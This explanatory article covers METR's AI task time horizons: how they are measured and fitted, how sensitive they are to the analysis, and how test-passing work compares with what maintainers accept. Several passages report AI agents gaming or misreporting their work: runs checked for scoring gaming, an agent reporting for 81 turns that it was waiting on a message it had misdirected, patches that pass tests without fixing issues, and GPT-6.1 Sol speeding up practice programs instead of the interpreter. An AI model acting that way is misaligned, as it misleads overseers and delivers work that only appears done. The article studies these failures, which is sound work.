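# AI task time horizons and real-world deployment time

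## Five kinds of time that are often confused

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known series of these figures. Forecasters use it because it places models released years apart on one scale, with a trend they can extend.

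METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Much of the measure's appeal comes from its use of time as the unit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though she works at METR and may be partial. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

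Hours can measure a person's work, how long a machine runs, or how soon a project will finish, so a figure such as "27 hours" is ambiguous on its own. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, people often misinterpreted the original graph because its measures are complex. Most of the misreadings come from confusing one kind of time with another.

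### Task length

An expert hour is one hour of work by a skilled person, and task length is the number of expert hours a task takes. METR measures most task lengths by timing paid professionals as they do the tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher estimates the length when METR has no usable timing.

Task length is a property of the task, so it does not depend on how fast AI models are or whether any has attempted the work. A time horizon is a property of a model, but it is expressed in the same unit because METR describes what a model can do by the length of the tasks it succeeds at.

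Work counts as one task only if it can't easily be split up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could work on them side by side. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Task length is also the time needed by someone skilled but new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. A developer who had maintained the same system for years might need fewer hours.

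The simplest confusion is between a working month and a calendar month. METR uses a one-month time horizon to mean 167 working hours, which is about forty hours a week for fifty weeks, divided by twelve. A calendar month has about 730 hours, so a reader who uses that figure overstates the length of the task by a factor of 4.4. That is a little over two doublings, so on a trend that doubles every seven months, the mistake shifts a forecast by about fifteen months.

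The same mistake is easy to make with shorter horizons. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, which means three eight-hour working days rather than one calendar day.

### Agent run time

Agent run time is the clock time that an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that acts in many steps, spends working on a task. The most common confusion is to mistake a time horizon for a run time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, or a bit more than three working days, not that the model works alone for 27 hours.

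Run time is how long the agent itself takes to do a task. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR, largely because they take fewer steps. An agent can often write a program in one go, where a person would write a piece, look something up and revise. METR does not publish exact run times because they vary greatly with the company that hosts the model and the software around it.

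A long run often reflects error rather than difficulty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was, copy it and start a server. The agent gave its own account the colleague's name, sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Repeated failures can similarly turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80.

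The word "alone" is a separate problem. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so a time horizon doesn't show how much supervision a long project would need. METR asked whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job with no feedback. It said there is no right answer, because none of its tasks tests this.

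### Attention time

Attention time is the human hours that go into specifying, steering, checking and repairing delegated work. It is separate from agent run time and can be shorter or longer. A developer who goes to lunch while the agent runs spends no attention time during the run, while one who watches throughout spends the full run time and may then need another hour to read the result.

Waiting for a model's output takes up a person's attention in some cases but not others, depending on what else they can get done in the meantime. METR listed this waiting time, along with prompting, checking and writing code by hand, among the things researchers would have to record before they could turn a time horizon into an estimate of how much faster research would go. Whether a wait takes up attention can't be determined from a log of the agent's activity. METR suggested screen recordings as one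 way to find out.

METR has since tested such a measure in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Each participant had eight hours of "active human time" to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 active hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This factor compares one model with the other, not AI with no AI. It is also based on the participants' hours, so the result would be quite different if measured in the agents' running time.

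### Lead time and adoption lag

Lead time is the calendar time from the decision to do a piece of work until the work is in use. Unlike the kinds of time described so far, it includes hours when no person or machine is working on the task.

METR's own evaluations show how much longer lead time can be than run time. METR evaluates a model with six independent runs on each task, or around 1,000 runs, which in theory should finish in about a day but typically take at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to arrange access to the model and choose the software that connects it to its tools. Infrastructure breaks, and runs have to be restarted. Several human reviewers then check any run in which the model may have gamed the scoring.

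Offices usually count lead time in working days, so an agent that runs from six in the evening until midnight uses six hours of clock time but no working time.

Adoption lag is the calendar time between the arrival of a capability and its wide, productive use. It covers many organisations, unlike lead time, which covers one piece of work in one place. Adoption lag can be long even when the first users have short lead times, because companies that don't yet let AI agents work on their code get no speedup from them. METR's graph plots each model at its release date, which is roughly when the adoption lag begins.

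### One feature, five kinds of time

Suppose a software company wants to let customers download their past invoices. A skilled developer would need 16 expert hours, or two working days, to build the feature. An agent builds it in 1.5 hours of run time, and the developer who delegates the work spends 3 hours of attention on it. When the company does everything by hand, the feature reaches customers 8 working days after the decision to build it, a lead time of 64 working hours. These round numbers are illustrative, and the run time makes the agent rather faster than METR's "several times" would suggest.

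| Kind of time | What it describes | The invoice feature |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | The work, in expert hours | 16 hours |
| Agent run time | The agent's clock | 1.5 hours |
| Attention time | The people who delegate and check | 3 hours |
| Lead time | The calendar, from decision to use | 64 working hours by hand |
| Adoption lag | The spread of a capability | No value for a single feature |

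Only the 16 hours can be compared with a time horizon. METR's method would predict that a model with a 27-hour horizon completes the feature more than half the time, provided that the feature were the kind of task METR tests.

In this case, comparing the agent's 1.5 hours with the developer's 16 makes the agent almost eleven times as fast. The developer saves 13 of those 16 hours if the result is good enough to use. Neither figure gives a new delivery date, because 48 of the 64 hours in the original lead time were not spent building the feature.

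### From benchmark hours to economic effect

Much of the interest in time horizons comes from the idea that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer observed that people who share METR's graph often imply this and sometimes state it outright. Others reject this inference. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that extrapolating the graph greatly overestimates the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* discusses why people were still doing so many short tasks themselves at a time when the best models already had horizons of about an hour.

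The two camps can agree on every number in METR's series and still disagree about the economic effect, because the series alone doesn't establish it. The inference from a long time horizon to a prompt economic effect has seven premises, and an error in any of them could make the hours overstate or understate the effect.

1. **The horizon measures real difficulty.** Tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and steadily so. The 16 expert hours of the invoice feature are then a fair guide to whether a given model can build it.

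2. **Success on the test means acceptable work.** METR scores most attempts automatically, as a pass or a fail. Code that passes would also satisfy the person who decides whether a change goes into the product.

3. **Benchmark tasks resemble delegated work.** METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified. What a company hands to an agent on an ordinary morning is similar enough for the success rate to carry over.

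4. **Little human time remains.** Attention time is small next to task length, as it is for the invoice feature (3 hours against 16), and it stays small as the tasks grow longer.

5. **Faster tasks mean earlier finish dates.** When the building takes 1.5 hours instead of 16, the lead time of 64 hours shrinks too, by enough for a customer to notice.

6. **Earlier finish dates mean more output.** A team that finishes sooner goes on to produce more, or to produce something more valuable, and the same holds for a research group or a whole company.

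7. **Organisations adopt promptly.** The adoption lag is short, so that the dates on METR's graph are also, give or take a few months, the dates at which the effects show up in the economy.

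## How a time horizon in expert hours is measured

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI agents, fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures, and reads the time horizon off the curve. A figure like 27 hours therefore depends on which people METR timed, which tasks it included and what shape of curve it fitted.

### Timing people

The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of a programmer's work that last 30 seconds or less, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, also by METR, each with a fixed rating of eight hours. In the middle of the range, people took 9 minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation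 and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data between formats using rules they had to infer from examples.

Every task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR gives its contractors the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The contractors are new to each project. They work professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average.

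METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which means multiplying the *n* completion times together and taking the *n*th root. Suppose three contractors build the invoice feature from the previous section in 8, 16 and 32 hours. The geometric mean is 16 hours, while the ordinary average is 18.7. The geometric mean suits these data because people's completion times differ by ratios. Here, one contractor took half the middle time and another took double, so the two cancel out.

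METR uses a researcher's estimate of a task's length when nobody tried the task or too few people succeeded, which is usual for long tasks but rare for short ones. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the 14 in the smaller suite, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

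The reason is probably cost. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everybody succeeded. The more than 800 timed attempts for the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total.

### Fitting the curve

METR runs each model several times on each task and records every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark based on human results. For RE-Bench, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

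METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near certain success for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. In the notation of METR's papers the predicted chance of success is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−x). With natural logarithms this simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task length. For each model, the fitting procedure finds the *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variations on one exercise don't outweigh the other tasks.

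When *t* equals *h*, the fraction in brackets is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, controls how fast success drops as tasks get longer. For any other success rate, METR rearranges the formula:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the bracket is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

The invoice feature has a task length of 16 hours. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the predicted chance of success also depends on the slope, β. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to β = 0.86. With that slope, (16/27)^0.86 is 0.64, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.64, or 61%.

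For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR measured in early 2026, the 80% horizon was closer to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to β = 0.60. The table applies both slopes to the same 27-hour horizon to illustrate the formula. Its numbers are not METR's results for a particular model.

| Task length | Predicted success, β = 0.86 | Predicted success, β = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
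| 1 hour | 94% | 88% |
| 2.7 hours | 88% | 80% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% | 72% |
| 16 hours | 61% | 58% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 36% | 40% |

The slope hardly matters near 27 hours. On one-hour tasks, though, the model with the flatter curve fails about twice as often (12% versus 6%), which someone who delegates many short jobs would notice. The 50% horizon doesn't show this difference because it is the same for both models.

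### What the 50% and 80% thresholds mean

METR uses a 50% success rate mainly because it is the easiest threshold to measure. METR says a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Its 80% horizons give a rough idea of more reliable performance. In the 2025 data, the threshold affected the length of the horizons far more than their growth rate, with 80% horizons doubling every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207.

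A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean it has an even chance on each one. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

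Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task across METR's data. The runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if each run were an independent draw at the fitted success rate.

Running a failed task again helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because the model will often fail again. A user who learns which kinds of task a model handles can choose those and succeed much more than half the time.

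### Published horizons from 2019 to mid-2026

The 2025 paper estimated a time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the larger suite in January 2026, and the table gives the new estimates for five of them in minutes.

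| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite | 95% interval, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR has published time horizons of 94, 110 and 121 minutes for o3. The differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, which METR calculates by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time.

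An unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimated horizon of every model, so errors in the horizons tend to be correlated. METR was therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. But the growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the new one. For models since 2024, it was 109 days and 89 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, and METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

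By spring 2026 the suite was almost too easy to measure the best models. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval that Cotra gave as 5.3 to 66 hours. No task was longer than 30 hours, and the best models reliably failed only a few, so the data put very little upper limit on the horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

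### The November 2026 update

METR raised that ceiling in its update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. The 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks with checkable answers. On these tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

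The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This comparison is crude because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, but the result is close to METR's new estimate of 3.6 months. That estimate falls between the doubling times from the January suite, which were 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The seven-month figure from 2025 is an average going back to GPT-2 and is now clearly too slow for recent models.

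Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have improved on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is slightly at odds with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps the designs were competent but not ones METR's staff would want to run.

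Part of the gap probably comes from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's horizon tasks are scored automatically, so they suit this kind of training. A horizon in hours could therefore be accurate for checkable tasks but a poor guide to how models handle tasks of the same length that require judgment.

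METR acknowledges this limit. The update's title says capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and Matt Putz, one of its contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

### How much the figures depend on the analysis

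A METR study from March 2026 gives the most detailed account of how the choice of analysis affects the measured time horizon. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6 because that model was closest to the upper limit of the task suite. The study compared the logistic curve with several alternatives that seemed about as reasonable. Some used the same slope for every model, some allowed more failures on easy tasks, and some assumed no formula for the curve.

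| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon, recent models | 80% horizon, recent models |
|---|---|---|
| A different shape of curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Correction for errors in task length | Down by about 30%, with 0% to 60% possible | Up by about 20%, with 0% to 50% possible |
| Cap of 8 hours on task length | Down by 10% to 15% | Little change |
| Private tasks only | Within 5% to 10% for most, down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most |

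Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% one because of how a logistic curve fits unexpected failures. Models occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial, and a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures. Fitting a few of them flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks and the 80% point to shorter ones.

In one experiment, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. When METR tested the curves on task families held out of the fit, the version with one shared slope for all models predicted best.

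Leaving out the public tasks in METR's suite would have cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of tasks account for this drop. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five remaining RE-Bench tasks, and Opus 4.6 did very well on these. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the high scores seemed legitimate because the model is generally strong at optimisation work.

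Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR concluded that reasonable choices mostly leave the estimate within the published interval, and that the selection of tasks matters more than any of them. That seems right, but the estimates stay within the intervals only because the intervals are so wide. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so the best single estimate for a model near the edge of METR's task suite is probably somewhat below METR's.

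### Whether the human times are too long or too short

All of this takes the human times as given, and critics have attacked them from both sides.

METR itself says its times are likely overestimates because the contractors lacked context. The 2025 paper measures the difference on a small set of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from METR's own code. METR gave the underlying issues to both contractors and the code's maintainers, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

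The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held at longer lengths, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. This is a rough conversion from a few tasks in one organisation, but the adjustment is far bigger than any in the table above.

METR defends the comparison as fair because the agent is also new to the project. This is persuasive for METR's purpose of measuring how capable a model is. But a company deciding which of its staff's tasks to hand over to a model would need to know how long those tasks take its own staff.

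Errors in individual task lengths also tend to inflate the top of the range. METR found that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, and these tasks determine the horizons of the strongest models. The 30% correction above is meant to account for this, but METR regards it as very uncertain.

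Horizons could also be underestimated, because METR discards failed attempts when it calculates task lengths. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so nearly half were excluded. People who give up would probably have needed the longest. Suppose a fourth contractor quits the invoice feature after 40 hours. METR's method would still give 16 hours, but if that person would have needed at least 40 hours to finish, the geometric mean of all four times is at least 20.

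*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. How much of this increase to accept depends on why people failed. The correction is sound if they ran out of time or patience, but if they misread the instructions, more hours wouldn't have helped, and counting the attempt as a very long one mistakes difficulty for length.

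ErnestScribbler also suggested that METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger contractors, which can't be checked with the public data. If so, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, the strongest models would have longer horizons than METR reports, and the trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Correcting for failed attempts and for noisy lengths changes horizons by similar amounts in opposite directions. A 30% cut followed by a rise of 28% to 47% leaves a horizon within about 10% of where it started. The two analyses used different methods, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that METR's statistical treatment of human times has no large bias overall. The horizons themselves remain uncertain for other reasons. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference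 between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

### Whether equal ratios of hours are equal steps in difficulty

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up the same space as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line on this graph represents steady progress only if each tenfold increase in human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. METR builds this assumption into its formula, which makes difficulty a linear function of the logarithm of task length.

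Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates how hard each exam question is from which students get it right. Treating the models as students and the tasks as questions, they estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then used a flexible curve to relate that difficulty to human time.

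The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat range, human time hardly predicts how hard a task is for a model, and a 25-minute task is on average barely harder than a 3-minute one. A model that can do the shorter tasks in this range can therefore do most of the longer ones, so a modest gain in ability can raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain.

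To check that the bend was not an artifact of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their curves on four and predicted the fifth. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the curves are nearly the same.

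The finding therefore has little effect on current horizons and more on how to read the history. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, and found that these scores, once rescaled, almost exactly reproduce METR's published horizons. So METR's line may be a good record of how able the models were, even for the period when its values in minutes mean little.

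Human time also correlated poorly with AI success when METR tried its method on video understanding. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same thing across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In domains where the method works, METR has found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 27-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of minutes in some other occupation.

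The same caution applies to longer software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason in principle why the straight line should continue beyond that. If the curve flattens again, horizons could grow from days to weeks with little change in what models can do. If it steepens, real improvements in the models would barely increase their horizons.

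## Passing a test and being accepted by a reviewer

In time horizon measurements, a task counts as done when an automatic scorer passes it. In a working software project, a maintainer responsible for the code reads each pull request and either merges it or asks for changes. METR has compared the two standards twice, and both times much of the work that passed the tests wasn't good enough to merge.

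### What a reviewer looks for

An automatic check runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones. It takes little effort to repeat, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A maintainer has to work with the code afterwards, so it also matters whether other people can read and change it.

Suppose the agent's invoice feature passes every test, and customers get the right file when they click the button. The maintainer could still turn it down because the agent wrote its own function for formatting dates when the project already had one, or because it changed the login code along the way.

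*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes what code must do to be mergeable. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. A patch (a set of changes to the code) has to solve the problem without breaking anything else and pass the project's build and style checks. It should change only what it needs to and follow the project's conventions. It also needs its own tests, which must fail on the old code, because a test that passes both before and after a fix is no evidence that the fix works.

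One task was to send all of a C++ project's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination, so the patch fails.

### Eighteen real issues, August 2025

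METR's first comparison used 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each one, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the same issues, then ran the tests from the human solutions, which the agent hadn't seen.

The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. That is close to the 44% that METR's formula gives for a 1.3-hour task, using the model's time horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.86. Judging by the tests alone, these issues were no harder than benchmark tasks of similar length.

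METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one didn't work correctly. Each of the 15 had at least three of the five kinds of problem METR looked for.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these pull requests mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The 26 minutes are a third of the time the maintainers took to do the work themselves, so a pull request that isn't ready to merge can still save a lot of work. The estimate covers only the repair, not the reviewer's time, and METR called it very rough because its own staff made it rather than the people who wrote the original code.

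Four test-passing pull requests are also too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If reviewers accepted half of such work, they would still reject all four one time in sixteen. Both projects have strict standards, so agents might do better where documentation and formatting matter less.

### Maintainers' decisions on 296 pull requests, March 2026

For its larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to review 296 AI pull requests. These covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects in which a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Five models wrote the pull requests, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 of September 2025.

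The maintainers reviewed the pull requests on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them which ones came from AI. They accepted each one or requested changes, gave their main reason, and rated how close it was to being mergeable.

As a control, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these changes as 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about minor points on which maintainers differ. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model whose changes are accepted 34% of the time gets a corrected score of 50%.

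After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Even allowing for how strict they were with human work, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. The result was similar when METR counted as a success any pull request that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being accepted.

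METR made some choices that favoured the agents, such as asking maintainers to overlook missing tests and removing leftover debugging files before the review. But it also assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the automatic tests, which could have understated the agents' performance if the tests were too strict. When METR checked 27 issues, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

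The reasons for rejection fell into three main groups: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem at all. The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without properly solving the issue.
- Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance over 3.7 Sonnet. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality.
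- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

Opus 4 improved on the previous model by any test-based measure, but the number of pull requests ready to merge hardly changed.

METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. The maintainers reviewed old issues without the automated checks their projects normally run, and they might have recognised some of the human changes. METR studied one benchmark and one agent set-up, and the newest model it tested is now more than a year old. The lack of feedback seems the most important of these limits for practical use, because an agent may be able to act quickly on a comment such as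 "use the existing function".

### What acceptance does to the time horizon

METR also calculated time horizons from the same data, once with the tests as the standard and once with the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
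| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR describes the difference as roughly sevenfold for Sonnet 4.5, but the ratio varies too much across the models in the table to divide every published horizon by seven. The test-based horizon is about twice the maintainers' figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about twenty times for GPT-5. The estimates are also unstable. SWE-bench gives task lengths only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and has few long or very short tasks, so some of the horizons lie outside the data.

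There is a mathematical reason to expect large and erratic ratios as well. Suppose reviewers accept a fixed share *a* of the work that passes the tests, whatever its length. The chance of acceptable work is then *a* times the chance of passing, and the length at which it equals one half is:

acceptance horizon = h × (2a − 1)^(1/β)

As before, *h* is the ordinary 50% horizon and β is the slope of the curve. The table applies the formula to a 27-hour horizon, only as an illustration.

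| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | Acceptance horizon, β = 0.86 | Acceptance horizon, β = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 90% | 21 hours | 19 hours |
| 75% | 12 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 60% | 4.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 50% | None | None |

If reviewers accept only 50% of the work that passes the tests, the horizon disappears, because even on very short tasks where the model passes every test, only half of its work is accepted. METR's acceptance rates are close to 50%, where a difference of a few points changes the horizon several times over. A model whose acceptance rate rose from 60% to 75% would almost triple its acceptance horizon, or more than quadruple it on the flatter curve, even if it passed no more tests than before.

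Maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes used as a control, and METR doesn't mention correcting these horizons for that rate. At *a* = 0.68 and the steeper slope, 27 hours becomes about 8, so a model whose work was as acceptable as that of the projects' own contributors would still appear to lose more than two thirds of its horizon. Part of the sevenfold gap is therefore probably due to maintainers being strict with everyone.

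The assumption that *a* is the same at every length is doubtful. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a survey of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub, found that unmerged ones tended to change more files and more lines of code. Human solutions to METR's March tasks changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the August study. A task that takes an expert 27 hours gives a reviewer much more to object to than the March tasks did.

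### Cases that the agent could not test

A reviewer also has to judge whether a change will work in situations that nobody tested. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures a version of this without reviewers. Its 26 engineering tasks include speeding up database software, designing an electric aircraft and reconstructing machine parts from drawings. Agents have 4 to 18 hours of run time per task. They can use a set of provided cases while they work, and an automatic scorer then grades the finished work on hidden cases. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result.

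On the 21 tasks scored on both provided and hidden cases, the agents' work scored 18 points higher on the provided ones. The three strongest models in this comparison averaged 64 on the provided cases and 48 on the hidden ones. Among the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

When Cole and colleagues had the models forecast their hidden scores, all fourteen guessed too high, by 21 points on average. On two tasks, agents given an extra hour and told to validate each change did no better than agents given only the extra hour, apparently because their checks resembled the cases they already had. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, but it sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them.

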